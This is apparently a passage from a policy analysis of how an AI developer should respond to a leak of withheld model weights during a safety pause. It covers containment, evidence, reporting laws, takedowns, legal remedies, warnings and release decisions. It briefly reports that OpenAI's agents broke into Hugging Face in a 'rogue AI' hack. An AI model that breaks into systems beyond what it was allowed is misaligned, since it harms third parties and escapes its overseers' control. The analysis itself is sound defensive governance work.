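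Publicly confirming a leak helps defenders, but criminals also learn from it that the files are worth downloading. The developer can confirm the leak privately to authorities, hosts and likely targets before making a public statement. It should not falsely deny the leak, because a false denial could breach SB 53's ban on false statements, and customers who believed it might not protect themselves.

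The developer should cut remaining access while it is still checking a suspected leak, because it can reverse an unnecessary freeze within hours but cannot recall a second leak. It should stop all copying of weights, replace passwords and keys, and do the same at partner firms. Freezing everyone's access avoids showing the leaker who is under suspicion. Safety staff will still need to use the model through a restricted server to work out what attackers could do with it.

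Investigators need to preserve the evidence before anyone rebuilds a machine or cleans up an account. They should turn off automatic log deletion, copy the affected systems, save the leaked files and the page that hosted them, and record who has handled each item. People with access to the weights should not run this work, since one of them may be the leaker. Outside investigators are also more likely to find a mistake that embarrasses managers.

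### Reporting duties

| Place | When does a leak of weights count? | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | When it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York | When it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |
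| EU | When it is a "serious incident"; the code of practice includes leaked weights | Without undue delay; 5 days under the code | August 2025 |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The California terms come from AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York deadlines from New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These rules may not last, because the Trump administration wants comprehensive federal legislation instead of separate state laws, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes.

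Because of the injury condition, an insider could publish an extremely dangerous model, and neither state would require a report of the leak until someone was hurt or the model caused some other catastrophic harm. Even the 24-hour rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so read literally, it would not apply to a leak that was about to injure people but had not yet done so.

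California's definition has already proved narrow. The state said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to ensure.

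Even before a leak, SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from transfer by "internal or external parties". A leak could therefore lead the state to ask whether the developer had followed its framework, even if the leak itself was not reportable.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The five-day deadline comes from a voluntary code of practice that helps developers show they comply. But a model the developer has withheld from everyone may fall outside the act.

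A developer should report a leak immediately, whether or not the law requires it. Waiting fifteen days is far too long when a public copy can spread in a day, and government agencies can warn hospitals or power companies that the developer has no contact with. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which removes one reason to keep quiet. However, the exemption may not cover a voluntary report of a leak that doesn't meet the legal definition of an incident.

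### What takedowns can achieve

Removing leaked files quickly matters more for a large model than it did for LLaMA. The files burner22 described would total 7.72 terabytes and take about 17 hours to download at a gigabit per second. A host that removed them within two or three hours would interrupt most downloads, and few people could run what they had received. A takedown doesn't delete copies that people have already finished downloading, and it does little to stop a torrent.

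American developers usually ask for removal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A host that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice avoids liability for what its user uploaded. If the user objects, the host generally has to restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues.

This procedure applies only to copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A developer can argue that weights are part of a computer program, which the law does protect, and that its engineers made creative choices about the data, design and training. The opposing argument is that copyright requires a human author, and an automatic process set all of the billions of numbers to make the model work better. The expense of training doesn't help the developer, because the US Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about telephone directories,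 that effort alone does not qualify a work for copyright.

Hosts may remove the files anyway. Their rules often forbid stolen or dangerous material, and few would want to be known for distributing a tool for attacking hospitals. The developer should arrange an emergency contact at each of the largest hosts before a pause begins, so that its first message does not wait behind ordinary complaints.

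Trade-secret law fits withheld weights better, since it protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A court can order people who knowingly received stolen secrets not to use or share them. But this protection weakens as copies spread. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, largely because so many people had already published it that it was probably no longer a secret.

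### Warning the people at risk

The people the model could harm need a warning even if a takedown seems to be working. If the model is good at hacking, they include the makers of any software in which it has found unfixed flaws, and the organisations that run hospitals, banks and power networks. If it could help make biological weapons, they include health authorities and the companies that make DNA to order.

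A useful warning explains what the model can do, how much computing power it needs and what to fix first, without including instructions an attacker could use. The developer can write most of the warning when the pause begins, because the tests that led to the pause have already identified the danger. Anthropic's defensive programme for Claude Mythos Preview would have a further advantage, because its members already have the model and could keep using it to look for flaws.

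### Criminal penalties

| Federal offence | What prosecutors must prove, in brief | Maximum prison term per offence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and meant or knew that it would injure the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | The person meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years |
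| Export violation | The person wilfully exported something without a required licence | 20 years |

Someone who publishes weights for free would have a weak defence in claiming that they wanted no economic benefit. The benefit can go to anyone other than the owner, and every company that downloaded the model would save the cost of training it. A bolder prosecutor might also charge the leaker with economic espionage, arguing that they knew foreign governments would download the files. That would be harder to prove than a secret sale to one government.

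Export law carries the longest maximum sentence but is the least certain to apply. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, before companies had to comply, it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Without a specific control on weights, prosecutors would have to rely on broader restrictions, such as those on sanctioned countries, military users and help with weapons programmes.

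Joshua Schulte's 40-year sentence is a poor guide to what an AI company's employee would face for leaking weights. His convictions included espionage over government secrets, and espionage laws would not normally cover a private company's model. The employee could still spend many years in prison, particularly if prosecutors charged several offences.

### Would punishment deter someone acting from conviction?

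Research on crime in general, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed in 2013, finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. This is one reason a developer should care about tracing leaks. If a leaker has a 10% chance of getting caught and would then serve ten years, the expected punishment is one year. Doubling the sentence would raise it to two years, while marks and logs that raised the chance of getting caught to 60% would raise it to six.

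People acting from conviction may not make this calculation. Daniel Ellsberg surrendered to the authorities after leaking the Pentagon Papers and faced charges carrying up to 115 years in prison, before a judge dismissed the case over government misconduct. Someone like him might welcome a trial as a chance to argue their case in public.

But many people hold their convictions less strongly than Ellsberg did. They have families and careers, and might leak only if they expected to remain anonymous. Telling staff that each copy is marked, without revealing how, would probably deter some of them. The threat of prison would also make it harder for a determined leaker to find a colleague willing to help. Penalties are therefore worth having, though they may not stop a developer's most committed opponent.

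### Whether to continue the pause

Once the weights are public, some staff will argue that the pause has lost its purpose. They will be partly right, because the leak gives criminals a model that law-abiding people still cannot use, and an official release would let law-abiding people use it too.

How much a release would add to the danger depends on how far the leak has already spread it. Let H be the harm that a release would have done before the leak, B its benefit, and s the share of that harm that the leak will now cause anyway. A release adds (1 − s) × H of harm, so it is worthwhile only if:

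s > 1 − B ÷ H

If releasing the model would have done four times as much harm as good without the leak, a release makes sense only if the leak is already causing more than 75% of that harm. A leak of a very large model may cause much less, because few people have enough chips to run a copy, whereas anyone could use a cheap public service. Good safeguards on that service would reduce the added harm and strengthen the case for release.

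It is usually best to release defensive tools first. The developer can quickly distribute fixes for flaws the model has found, offer free scans of important software and give more defenders supervised access to the model. These measures help the people most at risk without giving everyone the model. They work best against hacking and would do much less against a biological threat.

Whether to resume training is a separate decision. The developer has lost part of its lead because competitors can now study the leaked model, and it will be under pressure to build a better one. But until the developer knows how the weights got out, a more dangerous successor could leak the same way. Pausing work on successors is still useful because those models have not leaked.

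If the weights went secretly to one government or rival, the public still does not have the model, so the case for withholding it is nearly as strong as before. The developer should then concentrate on protecting that recipient's likely targets.

If a leak brings about the release the leaker wanted, other insiders who oppose a pause may conclude that leaking works. When the pause begins, the developer can reduce this risk by announcing that a leak will not by itself end it. If a leak does occur, having the original reviewers reassess the evidence also reduces the risk. They may still decide that release is now safer, in which case they should explain what changed. Keeping a pointless restriction just to deny the leaker a victory would hurt the people who have obeyed it.
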